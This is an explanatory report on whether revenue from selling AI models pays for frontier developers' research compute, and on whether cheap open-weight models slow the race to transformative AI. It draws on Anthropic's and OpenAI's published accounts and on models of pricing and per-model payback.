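# Whether AI Sales Pay for the Race to Transformative AI

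## The question and how AI developers pay for computing power

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They sell access to their models and spend the income, along with money from investors, lenders or a parent company, on computing power to build stronger ones. The ultimate goal of this effort is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People usually use "the AI race" to mean the competition to build it first.

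In 2025 and 2026, cheap Chinese models that anyone can download and run came close to the best American ones. This started an argument about whether such models slow the race. One side says that if customers can get nearly the same thing for less, the leading developers earn less and have less to spend on the next model. The other side says investors and rich parent companies will pay for the next model anyway, because they expect eventual gains far larger than this year's sales.

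### What developers sell, and what it costs them

A model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer sets through training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so any company with the hardware can run it or sell access to it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's commentary *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* notes that the developer may still keep the training code and data private. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or the developer's licensed partners.

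A model that is free to download still costs money to run. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish the weights later that month. Three days after the launch, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Developers sell access mainly through subscriptions and APIs. A person or office with a subscription pays a regular fee to use a chatbot or coding tool. An API lets software send requests to a model, and the developer usually bills for the amount of text processed. Many API customers are businesses that build their own products on the model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) calls them deployers and gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool that combines models from several developers.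 A deployer that has learned to get good work out of one family of models has a reason to stay with it, but publicly shared tools and adaptations weaken that reason by making it easier to move to a competitor later.

AI developers use computing power for two purposes. Serving compute, also called inference compute, answers users' requests, while research compute runs experiments and trains new models. Ben Thompson explains how their costs differ in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (2026). A company that spends $1 million on research has spent that amount whether it then sells $100,000 or $100 million worth of access, but its serving costs grow roughly in proportion to sales. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* calls training costs "sunk", meaning that the developer cannot recover them by selling less.

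Gross profit is what remains of revenue after the direct cost of serving customers, before research spending. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Operating cash flow is the cash the business brings in or uses up, excluding money from investors and lenders. A developer can have a high gross margin and still use up cash every month if it spends more on research than it earns in gross profit.

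OpenAI began selling access to its models to pay for research. When it released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and offered access through an API. According to Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights*, OpenAI reasoned that pursuing AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities) would take enormous capital and computing power, so it needed products it could sell.

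### The budget identity

A developer's spending on research compute has to come from somewhere, and simple bookkeeping lists the places:

**research compute = gross profit − other operating costs + new outside money − additions to cash**

Other operating costs include salaries, marketing and office rent. New outside money comes from share sales to investors, loans, and transfers from a parent company. Additions to cash are the money the developer saves during the year, and are negative if it draws on its savings.

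A hypothetical developer has revenue of 100. Serving customers costs 40, which leaves a gross profit of 60 and a gross margin of 60 percent. Other costs are 30, which leaves 30. The developer wants to spend 50 on research compute, so it must raise the other 20 from outside. If it rents its research computers, the rent counts as an operating cost and its operating cash flow is −20.

The table shows four things that could happen if a cheap open-weight competitor forces this developer to cut its prices by a fifth. In each case, the developer leaves its savings untouched.

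| | Revenue | Serving | Gross profit | Other costs | Outside money | Research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 100 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Same sales volume, same outside money | 80 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Same volume, investors make up the loss | 80 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Same volume, investors pull back | 80 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Volume grows by half, same outside money | 120 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 50 |

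A price cut of 20 percent can therefore take away more than half of the research budget or none of it. In the last row, gross margin falls from 60 to 50 percent, but gross profit does not change because the developer sells so much more. This requires a strong response from customers, with volume rising 50 percent when the price falls 20 percent. That is a price elasticity of demand of 2.5, where elasticity is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. The identity holds in every row, so it does not show which row to expect.

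### The squeeze argument

The claim that open-weight models slow the race by cutting the money for research compute is the squeeze argument. It needs five things to be true:

1. Open-weight models lower the prices that frontier developers can charge.
2. Lower prices reduce those developers' total gross profit.
3. Lower gross profit reduces what they spend on research compute.
4. Outside money does not fill the gap.
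5. Less research compute slows progress towards transformative AI.

Each of these can be partly true, and then the effect gets smaller at each step. If gross profit falls by 20 and investors replace 15 of it, the developer in the example loses a tenth of its research compute. Progress may slow by less than a tenth if researchers use the remaining compute better.

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, is the person most associated with the argument. In a post on X on July 17, 2026, which cloudmagazin (2026) quotes, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and wrote that they "deter further AI capex", meaning capital spending on chips and data centers. He sketched an end state in which only governments pay for frontier models. A few weeks earlier, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he had described the mechanism in more detail. A developer has a few months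 after a release to earn back what the model cost before it falls behind the frontier, competitors appear and margins shrink. Ball was complaining there about government delays to releases, but a strong open-weight model would also shorten this window by bringing competition sooner.

Ball works for a company that sells closed models, which is a reason to give Ball's view somewhat less weight. Supporters of open models have interests too. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia, one of those supporters, stands to gain when training is spread over many companies and none is strong enough to design its own chips.

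Nathan Lambert, a researcher who used to build open models and is therefore harder to suspect of defending OpenAI's margins, gives the fullest version of the argument. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026), he agrees with Ball and defends each step. Strong open-weight models cut the margins closed developers can expect. The developers then have less profit to reinvest, and investors put less into later funding rounds because they expect the companies to be worth less in the long run. Both effects delay the most transformative models. Lambert doesn't estimate the length of the delay, and he doubts the effects are strong enough to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from ranking among the most valuable companies in the world. He welcomes the delay because it leaves more time to work out the hard problems. He thinks open weights slow the building of stronger models but speed the spread of existing ones through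 the economy.

Two years before Kimi K3 the forum writer jessicata (2024), in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, had reached a similar conclusion with a small mathematical model. Let f(x) be what a customer would pay per day for a model that cost x to train. The best open model cost x and is free. One company sells a closed model that cost more, y. Customers pay only for the improvement, so n customers over m days bring in

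nm(f(y) − f(x)).

A better open model reduces the company's revenue. But as long as the open model stays behind the company's current product, it doesn't change how much the company gains by upgrading. If the company upgrades from y to a still more expensive model z, it gains nm(f(z) − f(y)), which does not depend on the open model x.

That changes when the open model is about to overtake the current product. Suppose that after k days it reaches x′, better than y but worse than z. A company that stood still then earns nothing for the remaining days, and one that upgraded earns f(z) − f(x′) per customer per day. The reward for upgrading becomes

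nk(f(z) − f(y)) + n(m − k)(f(z) − f(x′)),

which shrinks as x′ gets closer to z. With one customer, 100 days, a current model worth 20 a day and an upgrade worth 30, upgrading brings in an extra 1,000 if open models stay below 20. If an open model worth 25 arrives after day 50, upgrading brings in only 750.

The model leaves out serving costs and assumes identical customers and a single seller, and jessicata calls it simplified. It is useful here because it separates two problems that Ball and Lambert treat as one. A developer may lack the cash to train its next AI model, or it may have the cash but see less reason to spend it. The 2024 model covers only the second problem, so it would apply even to a company with unlimited savings, and it applies equally to an investor deciding whether to put money in.

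Readers found gaps in the argument of *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*. One commenter imagined a developer that would rather not push capabilities as fast as possible. It can hold back if it has no open competition, but some competition forces it to race to stay ahead, and too much bankrupts it. On this view, a little price pressure speeds up the race, and only a lot of it slows the race down.

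Many more people defend only the first steps, about prices and margins. Companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The research paper *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace, where the balance between open and closed models shifts with their relative price and capability, as it would if they were competing. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, argues that customers' option to switch is enough to hold prices down, and Patience (2026), in *Edition 15* of his newsletter, likewise holds that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share. Alderson draws on the theory of contestable markets but admits that the fit is loose, because the theory assumes that a newcomer has almost no sunk costs, and the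 cost of training a frontier model is nearly all sunk.

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies* (2025) that if American developers were already as efficient as their Chinese competitor, their computing costs would not fall along with their prices (the second row of the table). SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* says interchangeable models would be disastrous for frontier developers' margins, but treats that prospect as a fear that may or may not come true. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the pressure falls mainly on the model itself and less on the services around it, so a company that depends on its model for revenue may see its margins erode before it has built up other advantages. None of these arguments depends on the race slowing.

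Thompson disputes that lower prices will mean lower gross profit. He thinks frontier developers still reason as they did when training used more chips than serving, and high prices had to help fund the next training run. He expects the market for serving to grow much faster than training costs, so that developers can "make it up in volume" once they have enough computing power. This forecast is the last row of the table. The venture investor Tunguz disputes the conclusion instead. He asks whether rapid copying by open-weight developers will slow innovation, and answers that competition tends to speed it up, with Moonshot's new model architecture among his examples. He is writing about effort and ingenuity, and does not settle who pays for the computers.

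### The expectations argument

The expectations argument can be true even if prices, profits and margins all fall. It is an argument against the fourth condition, that outside money leaves the gap unfilled. According to this argument, investors fund frontier developers for a chance at transformative AI, so they will not stop because this year's margin dropped by ten points.

Its defenders are more scattered, and several make only part of the case. One of jessicata's commenters observed that people who get a startup off the ground are heavily selected for believing that they will succeed. News that money is hard to make would take quite a while to slow down training, and in the meantime competition would push companies to go faster. Lambert, in the same essay that defends the squeeze, expects American companies to keep making the best models, partly because American capital markets are larger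 and willing to invest in AI.

The effect of open-weight competition on outside funding depends largely on how investors expect to be repaid. If they expect repayment from future sales of access to models, the competition lowers their expected returns along with today's prices, and they may provide less money just when the developer needs more. Lambert makes this point about later funding rounds, and the fourth row of the table covers this case. Ball's remarks in June point the same way. He wrote that the data center boom assumes American AI companies can sell to practically the whole world, and that nobody builds a $100 billion data center to serve a hundred approved customers.

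Some backers want something other than profits from selling AI models. Lovely noted that cheap, interchangeable AI would help Microsoft, Meta and Google, which can use it to improve services they already sell, but hurt companies that sell little besides models. Governments care even less about profit margins. Another commenter on jessicata's post suggested that a government might see AI as a contest in which the first country to gain a large enough lead wins everything else. An open-weight release could then draw a government in by showing its researchers how to catch up, while making the business less attractive to a private company.

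## How much of the computing bill sales cover at Anthropic and OpenAI

A fall in prices can hurt research only to the extent that sales pay for it. Until 2026 outsiders had to guess how much sales contributed, because Anthropic and OpenAI were private and published no accounts. In June 2026 a journalist obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and in October Anthropic had to disclose its own when it applied to sell shares to the public. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in enough cash from its business to cover its running costs, including research. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter covered less than half of its costs.

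### Anthropic's revenue and costs

A company must file a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, with results up to the end of June. It added third-quarter results a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the interim results for 2026 are unaudited.

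Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its computing costs grew more slowly. In the first quarter of 2025, it spent about $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. By the second quarter of 2026, the figure fell to 48 cents. Over the year to that quarter, revenue grew almost fifteenfold and computing costs fourfold.

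Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, inverts this ratio, giving revenue per dollar of compute, and stresses that the costs include training new models. So if a company spent less than one dollar on compute per dollar of revenue, its sales covered the whole computing bill, including research, and left something for salaries and other costs.

The table shows figures for the three quarters of 2026, in billions of dollars. They come from Parekh's article and *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The first-quarter costs are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter costs.

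| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Other operating costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | $0.72 | $0.48 | $0.58 |

The second-quarter profit of $974 million was the first in the six quarters that the original filing covered. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. In the amendment, which Rijo quotes, Anthropic attributes the loss primarily to two items. It spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity.

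The short-term rentals made up about half of the quarter's computing bill, but Anthropic has not disclosed how much it would have saved at long-term rates. Without the donation charge, the company would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Price reductions and discounts also took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

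Anthropic used most of its compute for research in the first half of the year. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the computing bill for that period at $8.9 billion and estimates that less than a third of it went to serving customers. By that estimate, serving customers cost less than $3.0 billion in compute, while revenue was $16.3 billion. If that compute were the only direct cost of sales, Anthropic's gross margin would be above 80 percent.

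The true figure may be lower, because serving customers also involves support staff, payment fees and the cut that cloud companies take for selling Anthropic's models. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a margin in the same range. The technology analyst Evans (2026) thinks serving models clearly brings in more than it costs, but he adds that the industry is very far from working out its prices and margins.

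If more than half of the computing bill was for research, Anthropic spent at least $4.5 billion on research compute in six months, more than it spent on serving customers. It could cut research compute without immediately having to turn customers away.

### Sales for current bills, investors' money for future ones

One way to read these accounts is that Anthropic's sales paid its current bills, while investors' money was available for future ones. The cash figures for the first half of 2026 support this reading. Operating activities brought in $3.9 billion after Anthropic had paid for research and for serving its models. It spent only $482 million on equipment (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) because it rents most of its computers. In the same period, it raised $110.8 billion from investors and lenders.

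In the budget identity, Anthropic's new outside money for that half-year was $110.8 billion and its additions to cash were about $114 billion. Because Anthropic saved slightly more than it raised, outsiders on balance paid for none of its research in that period.

The longer record looks similar at first. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used only about $9.4 billion. Tully puts its holdings at $122 billion, which would mean it had used about $19 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company "has spent very little money".

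In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic's revenue of $2.5 billion did not cover the $4.4 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure. Its operations used $2 billion in cash. Investors supplied that cash, so they helped pay for the research behind the models that sold so well in 2026. This was little compared with what they have invested since, but the company could not have done without it.

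The operating cash flow also needs careful reading, because it is much higher than the operating result for the same six months, a loss of $693 million. About $2.3 billion of the gap is stock pay and donation charges, which use no cash. A similar amount must come from other sources, such as customers who paid in advance and suppliers whom Anthropic had not yet paid. American accounting rules also count interest received as operating cash flow. Anthropic held tens of billions of dollars for part of this period, so some of its operating cash flow probably came from interest on the money it had raised rather than from customers.

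Investors' money backs only part of Anthropic's future bills. The company has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its cash would pay that first year's bill almost twice over, but only about 15 percent of the total. The rest has to come from later sales or more fundraising, starting with the share sale it planned for late 2026. The cash probably also makes suppliers more willing to sign long contracts with Anthropic.

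Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Google owns part of the company and is one of its largest sources of compute. Amazon has offered it a credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic pays some of the money it raises back to these investors, and they have a reason to invest that doesn't depend on its margins.

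These figures show roughly how much a price cut would hurt. If Anthropic had charged a fifth less throughout the first half of 2026 and sold the same amount, it would have lost about $3.3 billion of revenue, and its operating cash flow would have fallen from $3.9 billion to about $0.7 billion. It could still have paid for all its research without touching its savings. In the third quarter, when operations brought in about $2.7 billion, the same cut would have left a shortfall of about $0.7 billion. Anthropic's savings could cover a gap of that size for decades. A price cut would matter much more if it made investors or suppliers doubt that the company could meet its commitments.

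### OpenAI's accounts

Ed Zitron published OpenAI's audited results for 2025 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Where's Your Ed At), and the Financial Times verified the documents. Revenue more than tripled, from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. Costs rose to $34 billion, leaving an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) breaks down the costs:

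| OpenAI in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 7.50 |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 |
| General and administrative costs | 1.57 |
| Research and development | 19.18 |
| Operating loss | 20.92 |

OpenAI's gross profit was therefore $5.57 billion, a gross margin of 43 percent. Marketing and administration together cost $7.3 billion, more than the gross profit, so outside money and savings had to cover the entire research budget.

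That conclusion depends on subtracting marketing costs first. OpenAI could have cut its marketing and used sales to pay for some of the research. A safer measure is that revenue covered 38 cents of each dollar of OpenAI's costs. Some of those costs were stock pay, which needs no cash, and the research costs include researchers' salaries as well as computers. Even so, OpenAI could not have run anything like its 2025 research program on what customers paid.

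Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, received close to half of the $34 billion. That is more than OpenAI's entire revenue for the year. Microsoft and SoftBank, another investor, together provided about 9 percent of that revenue.

OpenAI came a little closer to covering its costs in the third quarter of 2026 because its revenue grew faster than its losses. Revenue rose from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion, while its adjusted operating loss, which excludes stock pay, rose from $10.1 billion to about $10.9 billion. Its adjusted operating margin improved from −150 percent to −109 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) calculates the third-quarter loss from the revenue and margin reported in the press, so rounding affects it slightly.

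The loss per dollar of revenue therefore shrank while the total loss grew. OpenAI took in $3.3 billion more than in the previous quarter and spent about $4.1 billion more, or about $1.25 for each extra dollar of revenue. Growth on those terms does not bring a company closer to paying for its own research. The extra spending may pay off later, though, because much of it could have gone to unreleased models. Meanwhile, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

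### Why the published losses differ

The loss figures reported for OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things. News reports have given at least three figures for OpenAI's loss in 2025, and Anthropic's largest reported loss is more than a hundred times its operating loss for the same period.

| Loss | Billions of dollars | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2025, operating loss | 20.9 | Revenue less all operating costs |
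| OpenAI 2025, net loss attributable to OpenAI | 38.5 | Apparently OpenAI's own share of the total net loss |
| OpenAI 2025, total net loss | 60.4 | Operating loss plus charges outside operations |
| OpenAI Q3 2026, adjusted operating loss | 10.9 | Operating loss without stock pay |
| OpenAI Q3 2026, with stock pay | 13.5 | The same loss with $2.6 billion of stock pay included |
| Anthropic first half of 2026, operating loss | 0.7 | Revenue less all operating costs |
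| Anthropic first half of 2026, net loss | 80.7 | Operating loss plus charges outside operations |

OpenAI's largest item outside operations in 2025 was a charge of $41.55 billion. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) links the charge to the company's conversion from a nonprofit to a for-profit. The charge and the operating loss add up to slightly more than $60.4 billion, so other income must have offset about $2 billion of that. A person quoted by the Financial Times said the charge used no cash, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026).

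The smaller figure, $38.5 billion, is the loss "attributable to OpenAI". Other owners of parts of the business presumably bore the rest. The 2024 accounts fit this explanation, because the loss attributable to OpenAI that year, $5.09 billion, was also smaller than the operating loss of $8.78 billion.

Anthropic's net loss comes mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares worth $1 billion at the time. If the company's value triples, the investor's claim is worth $3 billion, and the company must report the extra $2 billion as a loss even though it has paid out no cash. The existing shareholders bear the cost, because they will own a smaller part of a more valuable company.

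Revaluations of this kind made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion first-half loss. Parekh mentions a calculation that removes this item, leaving a loss of $8.4 billion. But another $8.8 billion of the loss also came from revaluing financial contracts, so without both items Anthropic roughly broke even.

A company's losses on convertible notes it has issued grow when investors become more optimistic about it. Amazon, which held such notes from Anthropic, reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly because its stake in Anthropic had become more valuable. Anthropic's net loss was therefore a sign of investors' growing optimism, not that it was running out of money.

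Adjusted profit also calls for caution, because companies decide for themselves what to leave out of it. Anthropic leaves out stock pay and its donation charges, which gives it an operating margin of 19 percent in the second quarter and 15 percent in the third. Before the amendment appeared, Mowshowitz cited a Bloomberg figure of 11 percent for the third quarter. OpenAI's stock pay in that quarter was $2.6 billion, about 25 percent of its revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

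Ignoring stock pay makes sense when asking whether a company has the cash to buy compute, but less sense when asking whether the business is profitable, because employees who received no shares would want higher salaries. An adjusted operating loss also differs from the cash a company uses up, because it can include bills the company has yet to pay and leaves out equipment purchases.

### Comparing the two companies

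In the third quarter Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, but the companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys access through a cloud company, Anthropic reports the full price as revenue. OpenAI reports only its own share of sales through some cloud companies, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, the cloud company keeps $20, and serving the customer takes $40 of compute. A developer that reports the full price shows $100 of revenue and counts the cloud company's $20 as a cost. A developer that reports only its share shows $80 of revenue. Both have $40 left after these costs, but the first appears to spend 40 cents on compute per dollar of revenue and the second 50 cents. Anthropic reports the full price, so its figure of 48 cents would be somewhat higher if it reported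 only its share.

The difference in how the two companies count partners' sales caused confusion in the autumn of 2026. In October, OpenAI reported annualized revenue (the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year) of about $50 billion. That was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Many people took the lower figure as a sign of weakness, but Axios reported that month that the higher one had counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. The choice of method doesn't affect OpenAI's losses, because if partners' sales are counted in full, the partners' cut is counted as a cost.

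Free users make the gross margins harder to compare. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in 2026, of whom a little over 100 million paid, so roughly nine in ten used OpenAI's computers without paying. OpenAI began showing free users ads in February, and by August the ads were bringing in about $1 billion a year, which is small compared with its other revenue.

A company can count the compute that free users consume as a direct cost of its service, or as a marketing expense because some of them will later subscribe. The choice doesn't affect the operating loss but can change the gross margin substantially. If OpenAI's marketing costs for 2025 had included $2 billion of compute for free users, moving that sum into the cost of revenue would have cut its gross margin from 43 to 27 percent. A margin that leaves out free users shows only whether paying customers cover the cost of their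 own requests.

Anthropic depends less on flat fees than OpenAI does. In the first nine months of 2026, 21 percent of its revenue came from subscriptions and 79 percent from customers who pay by usage. When these customers send more requests, revenue rises along with the cost of serving them. This probably explains part of the gap between the two companies. OpenAI was moving in the same direction, with business customers providing about half of its revenue by the third quarter.

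Anthropic's accounts may also become harder to compare over time. Tully notes that Anthropic now plans to buy some of the chips for data centers that other companies run. Unlike rent, a purchase counts as capital spending, which operating cash flow leaves out. In its profit figures, the company spreads the cost over several years. If Anthropic buys more and rents less, its operating cash flow could rise without any improvement in the business. Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending, would be a better measure of whether sales pay for research. Anthropic's free cash flow was about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026.

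### Whether each model earns back its cost

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that yearly accounts make AI developers look worse than they are. He explained this with made-up numbers in a 2025 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison. A developer trains a model in 2023 for $100 million, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. That year the developer also trains a second model for $1 billion, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, and then spends $10 billion on a third.

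| Millions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from the previous year's model | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Cost of training the next model | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Result for the year | −100 | −800 | −8,000 |

Each of the first two models earns twice what it cost, yet the company loses more money every year. More generally, let c be the cost of the previous model, and let that model earn back r times its cost after the expense of serving it. If the next model costs g times as much as the previous one, the company's result for the year is

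rc − gc = (r − g)c.

The company loses money whenever g is larger than r, even if every model makes a profit. In Amodei's example, r is 2 and g is 10. A developer in this position could become profitable within a year if it stopped increasing its spending from one model to the next. If r falls below 1, each model loses money and growth makes the losses larger.

The ratio r depends on how long a model sells. If a model earns a gross profit of m per month and sells for L months, then r = mL/c, and the model needs c/m months to earn back its cost, c. Lower prices reduce m, and earlier competition shortens L, the sales window that Dean Ball described.

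Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026). GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for about four months, from August to December 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion in that time and kept about $3 billion after serving costs. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. On these estimates, r was about 0.6, and GPT-5 would have needed nearly seven months at the same rate to earn that back.

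Epoch AI published its estimate before OpenAI's 2025 accounts reached the press, and those accounts make the result slightly worse. The gross margin for the whole year was 43 percent, while Epoch AI had assumed about half. Research and development cost an average of $1.6 billion a month, or $6.4 billion over four months. With these numbers, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to earn back that $6.4 billion. That is probably too long, since OpenAI's spending was rising and the months before August would have cost less than the average. Neither calculation includes marketing, which would make the time to break even longer.

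Costs and income are hard to assign to a single model. Some of the research before August 2025 went into other products or later models. Most subscribers presumably stayed when GPT-5's successor arrived, so some of the successor's income came from customers who had signed up for GPT-5. Amodei's claim may therefore be true of a series of models even if it was false of GPT-5 during its four months as OpenAI's top model. But that is a weaker claim, because a developer has to keep paying for new models to continue the series.

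Anthropic's results fit the claim better. It spent about $7.4 billion on computing in 2025, for research and serving together. In the first half of 2026, it had more than $13 billion left from sales after paying for serving compute. After all other operating costs except research compute, at least $5 billion remained, or about 70 percent of the 2025 computing bill. Those other costs include the salaries of people who were working on the next models.

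This test is rough, because the filing does not match income to individual models, but it suggests that Anthropic quickly earned back what it spent in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the company made an operating profit while also paying for its next models. Its success depended on very fast sales growth, which slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

Developers also have to keep releasing new models. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar 2026). If Anthropic had released nothing new, some of those customers would have kept using an older model and others would have left for a competitor. To the extent that customers would have left, research is a regular cost of keeping them as well as an investment in future growth. A developer that cut its research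 to make up for lower prices could then lose a good part of its sales within a year.

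## How open-weight models affect prices and profit margins

The squeeze argument begins with two claims, that open-weight models lower the prices frontier developers can charge and that lower prices reduce those developers' gross profit. By late 2026, the first claim was well supported for cheap and mid-range models but much less so for the most capable ones. The second claim depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall, which nobody has measured well for the market as a whole.

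### Why downloadable models are cheap

Developers quote API prices per million tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Customers usually pay more for output tokens, which the model generates, than for input tokens, which they send to the model.

The licensed partners that sell access to a closed model usually charge the same price as its developer. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found five offers for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had 16 sellers, or hosts. A host of an open-weight model does not have to earn back the cost of training it. If it charges much more than the cost of running the model, another host can undercut it, so competition pushes the price towards that cost.

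Competition between hosts is strong for popular models and weak for obscure ones. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software can send requests to hundreds of models. The number of hosts and other sellers there grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Fourteen open models had at least ten hosts each, but 137 had only one. Prices for the same model varied a lot between hosts, partly because faster hosts charged more.

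Open-model prices also change more often. Weighted by usage, hosts changed the price of an open model in 10.5 percent of weeks, while sellers of closed models changed theirs in 0.9 percent. Most closed models' prices never changed after launch, and their successors often started at the same price. Competition among closed models therefore shows up mainly in new releases, which offer either better performance at the same price or nearly the same performance at a lower price.

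### How a lead in capability becomes a price

If an open model is available at roughly its serving cost, a customer will pay more for a closed model only if it is better in some way that matters to that customer. Let p₀ be the price of the open model, L the number of months by which it lags behind the closed one, and a the value to the customer of one month of progress. Let s be the value of everything else that favors the closed model, such as speed, reliability and not having to switch. The most that the closed developer can charge this customer is

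p = p₀ + aL + s.

Suppose both models cost 4 to serve, the open one sells for 4, each month of progress is worth 1, and s is zero. With a lead of six months, the closed developer can charge 10 and keeps 6 after serving costs. If the lead shrinks to three months, it can charge only 7 and keeps 3. The price falls by 30 percent, but the profit on each unit falls by half.

Customers differ in how much they value a better model. A shop that needs product descriptions translated may gain nothing from six months of progress, while a software company may gain a great deal. The Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* models this situation. Customers with simple needs move to the cheap open model, and those with demanding needs stay with the closed developer. The closed developer's best response is to cut prices in the middle of its range, where customers might choose either.

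Estimates of how far open models lag behind the best closed models range from about three to six months. Nagle and Yue found that the average time for an open model to match the best closed model on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* put the lag at about six months in August 2026. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was then scoring about the same as OpenAI's GPT 5.2 had six months earlier. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the lag has grown.

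Open models may lag further behind closed ones on the most valuable work than public benchmarks suggest. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that these benchmarks miss many of the improvements in the best closed models, and that those models are moving into longer and more specialized tasks. If so, a software company comparing models on its own projects would find a larger gap and would pay more to stay with the closed model.

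The other advantages, s in the formula, are easier to list than to price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* describes several. A company that has connected one developer's coding tools to its own systems has to redo that work if it switches. A bank or hospital may need a supplier that accepts legal liability, which it does not get by downloading a model. Speed is another advantage. Kimi K3, the Moonshot AI model that set off the debate in July 2026, wrote about 33 tokens a second at release, less than half as many as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

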